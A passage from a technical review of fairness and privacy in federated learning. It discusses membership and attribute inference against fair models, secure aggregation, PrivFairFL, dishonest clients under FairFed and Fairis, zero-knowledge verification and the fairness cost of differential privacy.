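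The defence is also meant to limit what someone can learn from the decrypted model. This type of encryption leaves small random errors in its results, which Bendoukha and colleagues treat as noise for differential privacy. Their estimates of epsilon for Adult range from 5.9 to more than 100. Even at 5.9, one record could make an outcome about 370 times as likely, and that estimate covers only one round of averaging.

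The estimates themselves are doubtful. Two of them, epsilons of 36.1 and 6.5, are for the same encryption settings and number of clients, but the smaller epsilon goes with the stricter δ. With the same noise, a stricter δ should make epsilon larger. For the accuracy tests, Bendoukha and colleagues chose settings that keep the errors as small as possible, so the models in the table probably had even weaker protection than these estimates indicate.

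## Does a fairer model itself reveal more about the people in its data?

Even if encryption hid every statistic and every client's update, anyone who can see the finished model's predictions can try to work out who was in the training data (membership inference) or what sex or race a person is (attribute inference). Fairness training can make membership inference easier for people in small subgroups, but it usually makes attribute inference harder because a fair model's predictions depend less on the attribute.

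### Fitting a small subgroup closely

Models tend to have a lower loss on the examples they trained on than on new ones, so a simple membership attack guesses that a person's record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, strengthened this attack by using a different threshold for each subgroup, then tried it on ordinary and fair models.

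Their first test used 2,500 synthetic records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup, people from the minority group with negative labels, had only about 25 training records. The table shows the neural network results for this subgroup. The attack score averages the percentage of members and the percentage of non-members that the attack classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| | No fairness constraint | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
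|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 47.8% | 81.2% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on new data | 41.6% | 53.8% | 39.1% |
| Attack score | 60.7% | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Equalized odds forces the model to do as well on these 25 people as on the much larger subgroup of majority-group members with negative labels. The model can't learn a reliable pattern from so few examples, so it partly memorises them. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on the training data but by only 12 points on new data, and the attack exploits that difference. Much of the fairness also didn't carry over to new data. In a similar set of runs, the equalized odds gap was 0.1 points on the training data and 27.5 points on new data.

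Equal opportunity didn't increase the risk, because it applies only to people with positive labels and this subgroup has none. Adjusting a finished model's decisions lowered the attack score from 63.9% to 55.0%. It equalised the error rates mainly by making the model worse for the majority group, so the model didn't need to fit the small subgroup any better. This favours methods that set thresholds after training, such as FedFaiREE, but an attacker who can see the original scores could still attack those scores.

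Chang and Shokri also trained decision trees on law school records. The next table shows the attack score for the subgroup on which the unconstrained model was least accurate.

| Maximum depth of the tree | No fairness constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| 15 | 87.4% | 95.5% |

Deeper trees can memorise more, and training them to be fair then reduces privacy more. The subgroup that loses the most privacy is the 2.7% of students who have negative labels and belong to the racial group that makes up 84% of the dataset, though Chang and Shokri call this subgroup "unprivileged". So the people who lose the most privacy aren't always from the demographic group that fairness training is meant to help.

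Fairness may not explain the whole increase. On COMPAS, the unconstrained trees had a racial gap of 9.7 points, which already met the loosest limit of 10 points. Yet training under that limit raised accuracy on the training data from 72.4% to 79.4%. The fairness algorithm combines several models, and the combination may fit the training data more closely whatever the limit is.

### The size of the group matters more than the method

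*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and a synthetic one, and found no general increase in membership risk. The algorithm that Chang and Shokri used did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. But it reduced the risk for random forests more than any other training method did. Random forests, which combine many trees, were the most exposed models in several tests. Reweighting slightly reduced the risk for single trees and neural networks.

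The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this by approximating one person's effect on the model's output for their own group as proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's size. One person supplies 4% of what the model learns about a group of 25, but only 0.04% for a group of 2,500.

The approximation also suggests why reweighting does little harm. It assumes that each group largely determines its own part of the model. Doubling the weight of every example in a group doubles each person's contribution to training that part, but it also doubles everyone else's in the group, so the two effects cancel out. In a real model, the groups share parameters and the weights also depend on the label, so the cancellation is only partial.

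### Fair models that resist attack

*When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result from Chang and Shokri's, for attacks on image classifiers. In the paper's main example, the model predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and the fairness method blends training images to weaken the link with gender. The table shows the accuracy of membership attacks on three sets of face photographs.

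| Dataset | Unfair model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

Fairness training made the models less confident about most of their training images, so those images looked more like new ones to the attacker. But the same change helps an attacker who can compare a fairer model's predictions with the original model's, because confidence changes more for training images than for new ones. An attacker could get both sets of predictions by using an online service before and after its owner corrects a bias, and could prompt the correction by reporting the bias.

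The combined attack is only 0.8 to 1.7 points more accurate than the attack on the unfair model alone. Most of the exposure therefore comes from releasing the unfair model, and releasing the corrected model later adds a little more. Clients in a federation receive the shared model every round, so a federation that starts with plain FedAvg and later adds a fairness correction gives every client both kinds of model.

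The different fairness methods probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, since blending images makes it harder for a model to memorise any one of them. Averaging over everyone can also hide the harm that Chang and Shokri found. In one set of their synthetic tests, risk rose by 6.9 points for the smallest subgroup and fell by 1.5 to 2 points for the other three. Those three subgroups contain 98% of the people, so the average risk fell by about 1.7 points, and the fair model was safer by that measure.

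### What an average success rate hides

An attack with low overall accuracy can still expose some people with near certainty. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One attack correctly flags 600 members but also flags 400 non-members, so it is 60% accurate and each flag is doubtful. Another flags 20 people, all of them members, so it exposes those 20 even though its overall accuracy is 51%.

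Privacy researchers therefore also measure how many people in the training data an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few others. Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, did this for three fairness algorithms on law school, bank marketing and COMPAS data. They found that results from standard attacks understate the leaks, especially for sensitive subgroups. Their stronger attack compares the model's output for a person with its outputs for people from the same subgroup who were not in the training data.

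This weakens the reassuring results more than it supports the alarming ones. Tian and colleagues found that most simple attacks identified almost no members when they had to avoid wrongly labeling non-members as members, so a fair model's resistance to those attacks is poor evidence that it is safe. But a strong attack's success on a fair model doesn't prove that fairness caused the leak. Proving that would require comparing the result with the same attack on an unconstrained model. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in theory, fairness can prevent unequal membership risk only against limited classes of attackers.

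### Equal approval rates hide the attribute

*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) studies attribute inference by an attacker who sees only the model's output for a person and has a separate sample of people whose attributes are known. The attacker uses the sample to learn which outputs are more common for men and which for women.

If the output is a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity limits this attack directly. The loan model in the first table of results approves 53% of men and 36% of women. An attacker who guesses "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused is right about 53% of men and 64% of women, an average of 58.5%. In general, the best possible score is

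attack score = ½ + ½ × | demographic parity gap |

With no gap, the attacker can only guess. Aalmoes and colleagues tested two fairness algorithms on income, criminal justice, medical and face data, and found that both defended against the attack. The only drawback was the loss of accuracy that fairness training causes anyway.

How much a model reveals also depends on which fairness measure it satisfies. The loan model already satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, and the attack still reaches 58.5%. A model's scores can also reveal more than its decisions. If the model approves equal shares of women and men, but most approved women are just above the threshold and most approved men are far above it, a person's score still gives a clue to their sex.

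The protection is limited by how fair the trained model actually is. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), an earlier audit by the same researchers, tested two fairness algorithms on five datasets. The risk of attribute inference varied widely and unpredictably as the proportions of the groups changed, because the algorithms made predictions more independent of the attribute at some proportions than at others.

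This is a particular concern in federations, where each client has its own mix of people. In the earlier example where one lender approves only men and the other only women, the shared model satisfies demographic parity overall, but anyone who knows which lender made a decision can tell the applicant's sex with certainty. Protecting people from an attacker who knows their bank or hospital therefore requires local fairness.

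### Two secrets, two kinds of evidence

The findings on membership and attributes are compatible, because a model can reveal that a person's record was in the training data without revealing the person's sex. Suppose a model approves women and men at the same rate but is much more confident about women it trained on than about other women. An attacker can use its confidence to help guess which women were in the data, even though its decisions don't help the attacker guess anyone's sex.

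The attackers also have different information. In these attribute attacks, the attacker sees only an output, while in Chang and Shokri's membership attack, the attacker already has the person's full record, including their group and label. This attacker doesn't need to infer the attribute, and demographic parity does nothing to stop the attack. An attacker who is missing only the attribute can still try to guess it from the rest of the record, as in Ferry and colleagues' attack.

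### Both attacks in a federation

All of these studies trained their models on pooled data. *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025) measured both kinds of inference in federated training. Its models detect people in photographs, and the sensitive attribute is skin tone, on a ten-level scale. Four clients had 8,000 images each, and the mix of people was similar across clients.

In RESFL, each client trains a second network to guess skin tone from the main model's internal features, and trains the main model to make those guesses fail. The server gives more weight to clients whose models are about equally certain for every skin tone.

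| Method | Membership attack | Skin tone attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62% | 43% |
| FedAvg with differential privacy | 59% | 24% |
| Wasif and colleagues' version of FairFed | 64% | 47% |
| RESFL | 57% | 18% |
| Guessing | 50% | about 10% |

RESFL had lower attack rates than FedAvg and was fairer, with a gap in true positive rates of 19.6 points compared with 23.6 for FedAvg. It also detected people slightly better. A federation can therefore improve fairness and privacy together. But RESFL is designed to remove information about skin tone, so its results don't show how fairness alone would affect privacy.

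The FairFed row isn't evidence that FairFed leaks more than FedAvg, because Wasif and colleagues' version weights clients differently from the published rule. Theirs gives more weight to clients with larger gaps between groups, while the published rule gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global one. Their version was also less fair than FedAvg on these photographs.

Other figures in the paper are harder to trust. The paper's headline claim is that RESFL reduces membership attack success by 37%, from 33.4% to 20.9%. Both rates are well below the 50% that guessing would achieve on the balanced test the paper describes, so an attacker could do better by reversing every answer. The separate evaluation in the table shows a fall of only five percentage points. In another test, a stronger fairness penalty narrowed the gap and raised membership attack success from 12.6% to 22.0%.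 These rates are also too far below chance to confirm Chang and Shokri's trade-off, though the pattern resembles it.

### What carries over from pooled training

An attacker who queries a finished federated model gets the same kind of predictions as one who queries a centrally trained model, so memorisation is a risk in both cases. Clients also receive all of the model's parameters in every round, so a curious client may be able to learn more than attacks that use only predictions would show.

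In a federation, a group can be large overall but small at each client. If 50 hospitals each have 10 patients from a minority, the final model learns from 500 of them, which should make each one harder to detect. But each hospital's own update reflects only 10 minority patients, and local debiasing may push the model to fit those 10 closely. A server that sees individual updates could attack them before combining them, whereas secure aggregation would hide them from the server. RESFL's experiments don't test this case because their four clients are large and similar.

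Some evidence from federated learning suggests that small groups are more exposed. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which clients with similar image data share a model. The larger group's model generally protected better against membership inference, so privacy-conscious clients in the smaller group switched to it and accepted slightly lower accuracy. Their departure could make the smaller group's model much worse for the clients who stayed. The clients were grouped by the kind of images they held, not by demographics.

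Reducing memorisation directly may avoid part of the trade-off. *FinP* (2025) adds a penalty that discourages each client's model from memorising its own data, to stop attackers from working out which client a record came from. A moderate penalty improved privacy and raised accuracy by 0.84%, but a stronger one prevented the models from learning useful features.

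## Can cryptography hide the statistics and still keep clients honest?

Cryptography can hide each client's counts and fairness scores from everyone else, but that makes them hard to check. Secure aggregation and secure multiparty computation add up whatever clients send, true or not. Methods meant to limit dishonest clients either rely on the clients' own fairness scores or check only that their numbers are possible.

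### What masks hide

Suppose the three clients in the earlier example of secure aggregation are hospitals with 12, 30 and 8 patients in some subgroup. Hospital A sends 12 + 41 + 17 = 70, where 41 is the mask it shares with hospital B and 17 is the mask it shares with hospital C. When the server adds the three messages, the masks cancel, leaving the total of 50. If the arithmetic wraps around at 100, the server can't learn anything about hospital A's count from its message alone, because for any count from 0 to 99 there are masks that produce 70.

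Suppose hospital B secretly gives the server its count and its masks. The server can remove the mask of 41 from A's message, but the mask of 17 that A shares with C still hides A's count. The server also knows the total, so it learns that A and C have 20 patients between them. If C colludes too, the server can get A's count by subtracting B's and C's counts from the total, however good the masks are.

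An exact total can also reveal hospitals' counts without collusion. If the total is zero, every hospital's count is zero. Comparing totals from different rounds reveals more, as in the earlier examples of a departing patient and a missing hospital.

### PrivFairFL: totals that nobody sees exactly

PrivFairFL adds noise before anyone sees a total. It is designed for phones, where a count of one woman reveals the owner's sex. The published version, *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025), describes two corrections, one before training and one after.

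The correction before training is a form of global reweighting:

1. Each phone counts its examples in the four subgroups and splits every count into random-looking shares, which it sends to different servers.
2. Each server adds up the shares it has received.
3. The servers jointly generate random noise, also in shares, and add it to the totals.
4. They calculate one weight per subgroup from the noisy totals and publish the weights.
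5. The phones use these weights in training.

The table shows the first two steps for three phones, two of which each have one positively labeled example from a woman. In this simple version, each server gets one share, and the arithmetic again wraps around at 100.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phone | 37 | 85 | 79 | 1 |
| Second phone | 12 | 64 | 24 | 0 |
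| Third phone | 90 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Server's total | 39 | 54 | 9 | 2 |

No server can tell what any phone sent. The servers also add the noise while their totals are still in shares, so they never reconstruct the exact answer of 2. No single server knows how much noise was added, so none can subtract it later.

PrivFairFL's weights differ from those of Kamiran and Calders. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, give the formula as

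weight = total number of examples / (4 × noisy subgroup count)

This gives all four subgroups the same total weight. The next table compares the two formulas for the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, leaving out the noise.

| Subgroup | People | Kamiran and Calders | PrivFairFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 100 | 1.75 | 5.00 |
| Women, negative | 400 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Men, positive | 600 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
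| Men, negative | 900 | 1.08 | 0.56 |

Both formulas remove the link between sex and label. But PrivFairFL's weights also raise the overall share of positive labels from 35% to 50%, so a model trained with them will tend to approve more people. The smallest subgroup gets a very large weight, so errors in its count matter more.

Anyone can work backwards from these weights to the subgroups' shares of the data, as with other global weights. The differential privacy guarantee still holds, because the weights reveal nothing beyond what the noisy counts reveal.

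### Why it matters who adds the noise

If each phone added its own noise and sent the result openly, no one would need several servers, but the errors would add up. Suppose 10,000 phones hold one example each, and 500 of the examples come from women with positive labels. At an epsilon of 1, a standard choice of noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation of the total | Typical range of the weight |
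|---|---|---|
| The servers, once | 1.4 | 4.99 to 5.01 |
| Every phone | 141 | 3.9 to 7.0 |

The noise in the second row grows with the square root of the number of phones. It would be a much smaller problem for a federation of ten banks, where the standard deviation would be about 4.5 and the counts would probably be larger.

The extra servers add overhead, though the reweighting step should need little computation or communication. Three shares of four counts take 96 bytes if each number uses eight bytes, and a phone sends them only once. By comparison, a model with a million parameters takes about four megabytes in every round. The servers can add shares without communicating with each other, and they generate noise and calculate weights only once. This work seems unlikely to become a major bottleneck with four counts per phone, although El Bacha and colleagues argue that this kind of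 computation does with thousands of clients.

Their objection about trust is stronger. The servers need operators that don't collude, and a company that already has one server may struggle to find suitable partners. In the scheme where each server holds two of the three shares, any two servers could reconstruct every phone's counts. El Bacha and colleagues therefore use secure aggregation with a single server.

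### Choosing thresholds without seeing scores

PrivFairFL's other correction sets a decision threshold for each group without changing the trained model. To do this, the servers need the distribution of the model's scores in each subgroup, which the phones supply in shares.

Suppose the model approves 75% of creditworthy men but only 60% of creditworthy women at a threshold of 0.5. If the noisy totals show that 75% of creditworthy women score above 0.4, the servers can publish a threshold of 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men. Each phone then applies its owner's threshold, so the servers don't have to learn the owner's sex. Someone who sees both the score and the decision may still learn it, because only a woman could be approved with a score of 0.45.

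The 2025 version of PrivFairFL also includes a private way to calculate group fairness measures across phones, since no phone can calculate them alone. Pentyala and colleagues report that their approach trains fair and accurate models on real datasets.

The noise in the counts and thresholds doesn't protect the models that phones send during training, so PrivFairFL uses differential privacy there as well.

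### A false count can reverse the correction

PrivFairFL and secure aggregation can hide a client's count whether it is true or false. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) points out that secure aggregation doesn't verify that clients have done their calculations correctly.

A single false report can do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of global reweighting with two banks, the first bank has 40 women with positive labels and 360 with negative ones. Suppose it reports 340 and 60 instead. The totals and the Kamiran and Calders weights become:

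| Subgroup | True total | True weight | Reported total | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 100 | 1.75 | 400 | 0.63 |
| Women, negative | 400 | 0.81 | 100 | 2.50 |
| Men, positive | 600 | 0.88 | 600 | 1.25 |
| Men, negative | 900 | 1.08 | 900 | 0.83 |

With the true weights, 35% of both women and men have positive labels in the weighted data. With the false weights, 6% of women and 50% of men do, so the gap has grown from the original 20 points to 44. The server has no reason to reject the bank's counts, because the bank still reports 400 women and 1,000 customers in all. If there are only two banks, the second could subtract its own counts from the totals and see that the first claims an unusually high share of creditworthy women. In a larger federation, a single bank's claim would be much harder to isolate.

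FairFed gives clients even more room to lie, because they calculate their own aggregation weights. In the earlier example with three banks, the small bank has a mismatch of 0.21 and its weight should fall from 0.20 to 0.11. If it reports a mismatch of zero instead, the average mismatch falls from 0.12 to 0.05. All three banks then calculate their weights from this false average:

| | Large bank | Medium bank | Small bank |
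|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weight | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Weight after the lie | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The weights still add up to 1, so the totals don't reveal the small bank's lie. The secure aggregation that Ezzeldin and colleagues added to protect clients also makes the lie hard to detect.

### Can a biased client gain weight without lying?

Trivedi and colleagues study a client that deliberately trains a biased model but reports its fairness score truthfully. The client keeps its model accurate, so defences that screen for inaccurate models may miss it. Earlier research found that a single such client can substantially widen the gap between groups, and that FairFed doesn't reliably prevent this.

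They prove that such a client can gain weight under FairFed by matching the global score. Its mismatch is then zero, and the update rule becomes

new weight = old weight + β × average mismatch

If any other client has a mismatch, the average is positive and the biased client's weight rises. In one calculation with three equal clients, where the two honest clients' scores are fixed at 0.10 and 0.85, the biased client has all the weight after four rounds. In real training, those scores would change with the model.

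Trivedi and colleagues use a size-weighted average of local gaps as the global score, whereas FairFed computes it from group counts. This difference doesn't affect their proof, which treats the global score as a fixed number that the client knows and can match. FairFed sends clients that number. Under the published rule, though, a client would have to match the direction of the global gap as well as its size.

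A more important assumption in Trivedi and colleagues' analysis is that each client's score describes the model the client has just trained, so the client can steer its score through training. The published FairFed algorithm instead scores the shared model on each client's data before local training begins. A client that reports its score honestly therefore can't choose it directly, and the attack is harder than the theorem implies. A client could also skip the attack and falsely report a mismatch of zero.

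### When the global score hides the danger

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the matching strategy limits how unfair the attacker can be. If the global score is an average, a client that keeps matching it ends up with the honest clients' average score. When those clients are perfectly fair, the attacker can keep its mismatch at zero only by becoming fair too.

This limit does depend on the averaging, and it fails for FairFed's real score. Take the college example, in which both departments have a local EOD of zero and the global EOD is −0.48. Now add a third department with 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, which accepts 26 of the women and 74 of the men. The global EOD stays at −0.48. With β at 1, FairFed would change the weights as follows:

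| | Department A | Department B | New department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local EOD | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Mismatch | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Old weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New weight | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The only department with a local gap now has 82% of the weight. It got this weight without lying or attacking anything, even though the other two departments had perfect local scores.

In Trivedi and colleagues' own test, which used averaged scores, the attacker gained little by trying to match the global score. On German credit data, the attacker's weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349, but its model became much fairer in the process. On Taiwanese credit data and the Adult dataset, the attacker failed to match the global score within 16 rounds.

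### Fairis: less weight for larger gaps

Fairis, the rule that Trivedi and colleagues propose, ignores the global score. Each client's weight depends on the size of its own local EOD, written F, which runs from 0 (fair) to 1:

weightₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

The setting η must be greater than 1 so that every client keeps some weight. Values close to 1 penalise bias most. A variant multiplies each client's term by its number of examples, as FedAvg does. The table shows both versions for the three banks, whose local EODs are −0.20, −0.05 and +0.10, with η set to 1.01.

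| | Large bank | Medium bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| FairFed | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Fairis | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Fairis with sizes | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Fairis lowers the weight of the large bank, which has the widest gap, while FairFed raises it. But most of the change under Fairis comes from ignoring the banks' sizes. When Fairis accounts for size, its weights are close to FedAvg's, because gaps of 5 to 20 points are small compared with η.

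Trivedi and colleagues prove that a client's weight falls as its gap grows, if the other scores stay the same. The same holds for the combined weight of a colluding minority. A client could make up for a small weight by sending a very large model update, so the server shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. To do that, the server must see each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Clients also send their fairness scores openly. As published, Fairis therefore gives up much of the privacy that FairFed's current version provides.

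### How well Fairis contained a biased client

The main tests had three clients, one deliberately biased, and the clients shared only the first two of their networks' four layers. Each cell shows the biased client's weight followed by the honest clients' average EOD, under the strongest attack. FairFed here uses the averaged global score.

| Method | German credit | Taiwanese credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
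| FedAvg | 0.395, 0.378 | 0.210, 0.485 | 0.303, 0.519 |
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.420 | 0.333, 0.542 | 0.333, 0.479 |
| FairFed | 0.380, 0.356 | 0.000, 0.466 | 0.180, 0.499 |
| Fairis | 0.005, 0.386 | 0.048, 0.409 | 0.183, 0.510 |
| Fairis with sizes | 0.007, 0.384 | 0.007, 0.382 | 0.185, 0.525 |

Fairis almost removed the biased client's influence on the two credit datasets, but this made the honest clients' models clearly fairer only on the Taiwanese data. On the German data, their EOD was slightly worse than with FedAvg. The paper's text reports an improvement from 0.390 to 0.364, which doesn't match its table. With only three runs per setting, small differences may be due to chance.

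Under Fairis, the strongest attack also raised or lowered the accuracy of the biased client's model by at least 11 percentage points, so simpler checks might have caught it. Subtler attacks are a better test. On the Taiwanese data, Fairis gave a client whose accuracy changed by less than four points a weight between 0.15 and 0.27, below the equal share of 0.33. On Adult, it gave weaker attackers slightly more than an equal share, because the formula gives extra weight to any client whose gap is smaller than average and the honest clients had larger gaps than the attacker.

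Fairis can also make the model less fair when no client is attacking. With ten honest clients, its average EOD on the Taiwanese data was 0.467, compared with 0.426 for FedAvg and 0.382 for FairFed. On Adult, it was 0.251, compared with 0.209 for FedAvg and 0.173 for FairFed. Fairis also can't detect a global gap when every local gap is zero, as in the original college example.

### Honest scores from dishonest clients

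The most serious limit is the assumption that clients report their scores honestly. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, three clients have EODs of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. Fairis gives the most biased client a weight of 0.09. If that client reported a score of zero, its weight would rise to 0.38, the highest of the three.

Fairis therefore protects against a client that sabotages its model and then truthfully reports how biased the model is. That could describe a client with badly biased data and no bad intentions, or one that can tamper with its training but not with the software that measures fairness. A client that can tamper with both has an incentive to report a false score. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that checking who sent a score doesn't help, because a legitimate client can still send a false one.

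One of the researchers also checked the paper's main security proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that clients report honestly, so the check confirms the algebra but doesn't test that assumption.

### What CryptoFair-FL verifies

Ali and colleagues' CryptoFair-FL tries to provide both secrecy and verification. To measure demographic parity, each client counts how many people in each of two groups the model approves and refuses. It adds noise to the four counts and encrypts them. The server adds the encrypted counts without decrypting them, and a minimum number of clients then decrypt the totals together. The totals give the global gap in approval rates between the groups, which training uses to adjust the model.

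To catch dishonest clients, the system also requires each client to send a commitment and a range proof. A commitment hides a number but stops the client from changing it later. The range proof shows that the hidden count lies between zero and the client's number of records. It is a zero-knowledge proof, which means it reveals nothing else about the count.

This stops a bank with 1,000 customers from reporting 10,000 approved women, or −300. It also limits the harm from smaller lies. If the federation has 40,000 women, the same bank can change the number of approved women by at most 1,000. That moves women's approval rate by at most 2.5 percentage points if the number of women stays the same. These limits work only if the others know how many customers the bank really has.

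A range proof still lets the bank report any count within the range. It would accept the false count of 340 from the reweighting example, because the bank has 1,000 customers. Ali and colleagues include false statistics among the attacks that their protocol must detect, but a range proof detects only impossible ones. Their algorithms also have clients commit to exact counts but encrypt noisy ones, with no step to prove that the two match. So "verifiable fairness" here means that the federation can check the sum and rule out impossible inputs, but can't check that the gap is real.

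### CryptoFair-FL's results and costs

In their main test, Ali and colleagues predict deaths in intensive care using data from 523,740 admissions, divided among 30 simulated hospitals. Race, recorded as white or non-white, is the sensitive attribute. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Method | Demographic parity gap in points | Area under the curve |
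|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23.1 | 0.872 |
| Local fairness constraints | 14.2 | 0.854 |
| CryptoFair-FL | 3.1 | 0.857 |
| Pooled fair training | 1.8 | 0.868 |

CryptoFair-FL came close to pooled training in a test where every hospital reported its counts honestly. The result therefore supports using global statistics but doesn't show whether the checks work.

CryptoFair-FL took 44 seconds per round to verify fairness with 30 clients and 187 seconds with 100. A simpler encrypted method took more than 25 hours with 100 clients. According to the paper's summary, CryptoFair-FL needs 2.3 times as much computation as FedAvg, but in the paper's tables that figure matches the ratio of data sent per round, 10.8 gigabytes compared with 4.7. Secure aggregation without a fairness check already sends 9.4 gigabytes, so the check adds only about 15%.

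The security claims need similar care. The summary says that attackers succeed less than 5% of the time, but the table of attacks shows success rates of 49% to 52%. That is still good protection, since guessing between two equally likely answers would do about as well. The system also relies on a partly trusted coordinator and an honest majority of clients.

### Proving that a score is correct

A stronger check would require each client to prove that it calculated its fairness score correctly. In principle, a bank could commit to its customer records before training, then give a zero-knowledge proof that the reported EOD follows from those records and the current model. The server would learn the score, or only its contribution to an encrypted total, and nothing else about the customers.

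Existing systems do parts of this. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove that the performance scores they report are correct, and the server uses the scores to decide which models to accept. The paper proposes scoring each client's model by its similarity to a benchmark model, partly because that is easy to prove. This similarity depends only on the two models, whereas a fairness score also depends on private records. *ZKP-FedEval* applies zero-knowledge proofs to federated evaluation, in which clients calculate measures such as loss on their own test data.

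Proving an EOD directly would mean proving the model's prediction for every person with a positive label, which is slow for large networks. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by proving a bound on unfairness from the model's parameters and some summary information about the data, which would have to be true for the bound to hold. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. That might be fast enough to check the finished model, but repeating it in each of several hundred rounds would add hours to training.

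Even a perfect proof covers only the records that the client committed to. A bank could commit to invented customers for whom the model is fair, and then prove a correct score for them. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare some of the committed records with the bank's real accounts. Trivedi and colleagues are still working on another possible solution, a protocol that checks the reported scores against fresh samples.

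## What does differential privacy cost in fairness and accuracy?

Differential privacy requires noise, which a federation can add to the group statistics that clients report, to the models they train, or to both. Noise on a count that clients report once does little harm to fairness or accuracy unless the subgroup is small. Noise on models usually does more harm because clients update them repeatedly, and it can widen the gap between groups that a fairness method is meant to close.

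### Noise on a subgroup count

In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, PrivFairFL gives the 100 women with positive labels a weight of 2,000 / (4 × 100) = 5. The usual way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of √2/ε. Adding or removing one person changes only one of the four subgroup counts, so adding this noise to each count gives ε-differential privacy for all four together.

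At an epsilon of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. An error of that size changes the count of 100 to 86 or 114, and the weight to 5.8 or 4.4. The same error hardly matters for the 900 men with negative labels, whose weight stays between 0.55 and 0.56.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares this noise with ordinary sampling error. In a group of n people, the noise on a rate, such as the share approved, is about √2/(εn). The sampling error is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true rate. The table gives both in percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

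| Group size | Sampling error | Noise at epsilon 1 | Noise at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 56.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At an epsilon of 1, the noise is smaller than the sampling error even for a group of 25 people. At an epsilon of 0.1, it is larger for any group of fewer than 800.

These figures assume that the noise is added once, to the total. If 100 clients each add their own noise, the errors build up as in the earlier phone example, and the total's standard deviation is about 141. That is larger than the count itself, so the noisy count and the weight would both be negative about a quarter of the time.

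PrivFairFL avoids this by using several servers, and El Bacha and colleagues describe a way to avoid it with one server and secure aggregation. Each of the 100 clients adds a random whole number with a standard deviation of 1.4, and these numbers add up to Laplace-like noise with a standard deviation of 14. A client's own share of the noise is too small to protect its count if the server sees that count alone. If some clients drop out or reveal their shares, the noise protecting the others is weaker than planned.

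### Reports in every round use up the budget

Clients can reuse weights based on noisy counts for hundreds of rounds without further privacy loss, because calculations on those counts can't weaken their differential privacy guarantee. FedFB, FedGFT and FairFed need new fairness reports in every round, and each report uses part of the privacy budget, the total epsilon that the federation allows.

The simplest accounting rule adds up the epsilons from each round. A budget of 1 spread over 100 rounds leaves 0.01 per round, and Laplace noise on a count then has a standard deviation of 141. If the clients report how many of the 500 women in the example the current model approves, an error of 141 shifts the women's approval rate by 28 percentage points, more than the 24-point gap being measured.

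The federation can add less noise if it draws the noise from a normal distribution and allows a small probability, δ, that the privacy guarantee fails. The noise then grows only with the square root of the number of reports. With δ at 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 48 women per round, or 10 points, so the federation could detect a 24-point gap but not a 3-point one. With ten reports instead of 100, the standard deviation would fall to about 3 points.

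Privacy noise is a particular problem for FedFB. With two groups, its server uses only the sign of the gap between them, so once the gap is small, noise would often push the weights in the wrong direction. *FedPF* (2025) notes more generally that stricter differential privacy hides the disparities that fairness methods need to detect.

### What one epsilon protects

The meaning of an epsilon depends on whether it protects one record or all of a client's data. For a phone with one record, the two are the same. For a bank with 1,000 customers, hiding the bank's whole contribution to a count can take 1,000 times as much noise as hiding one customer's. At an epsilon of 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 14 to about 14,000. Federations of banks or hospitals therefore tend to protect individual records, which leaves each organisation's overall mix of people exposed.

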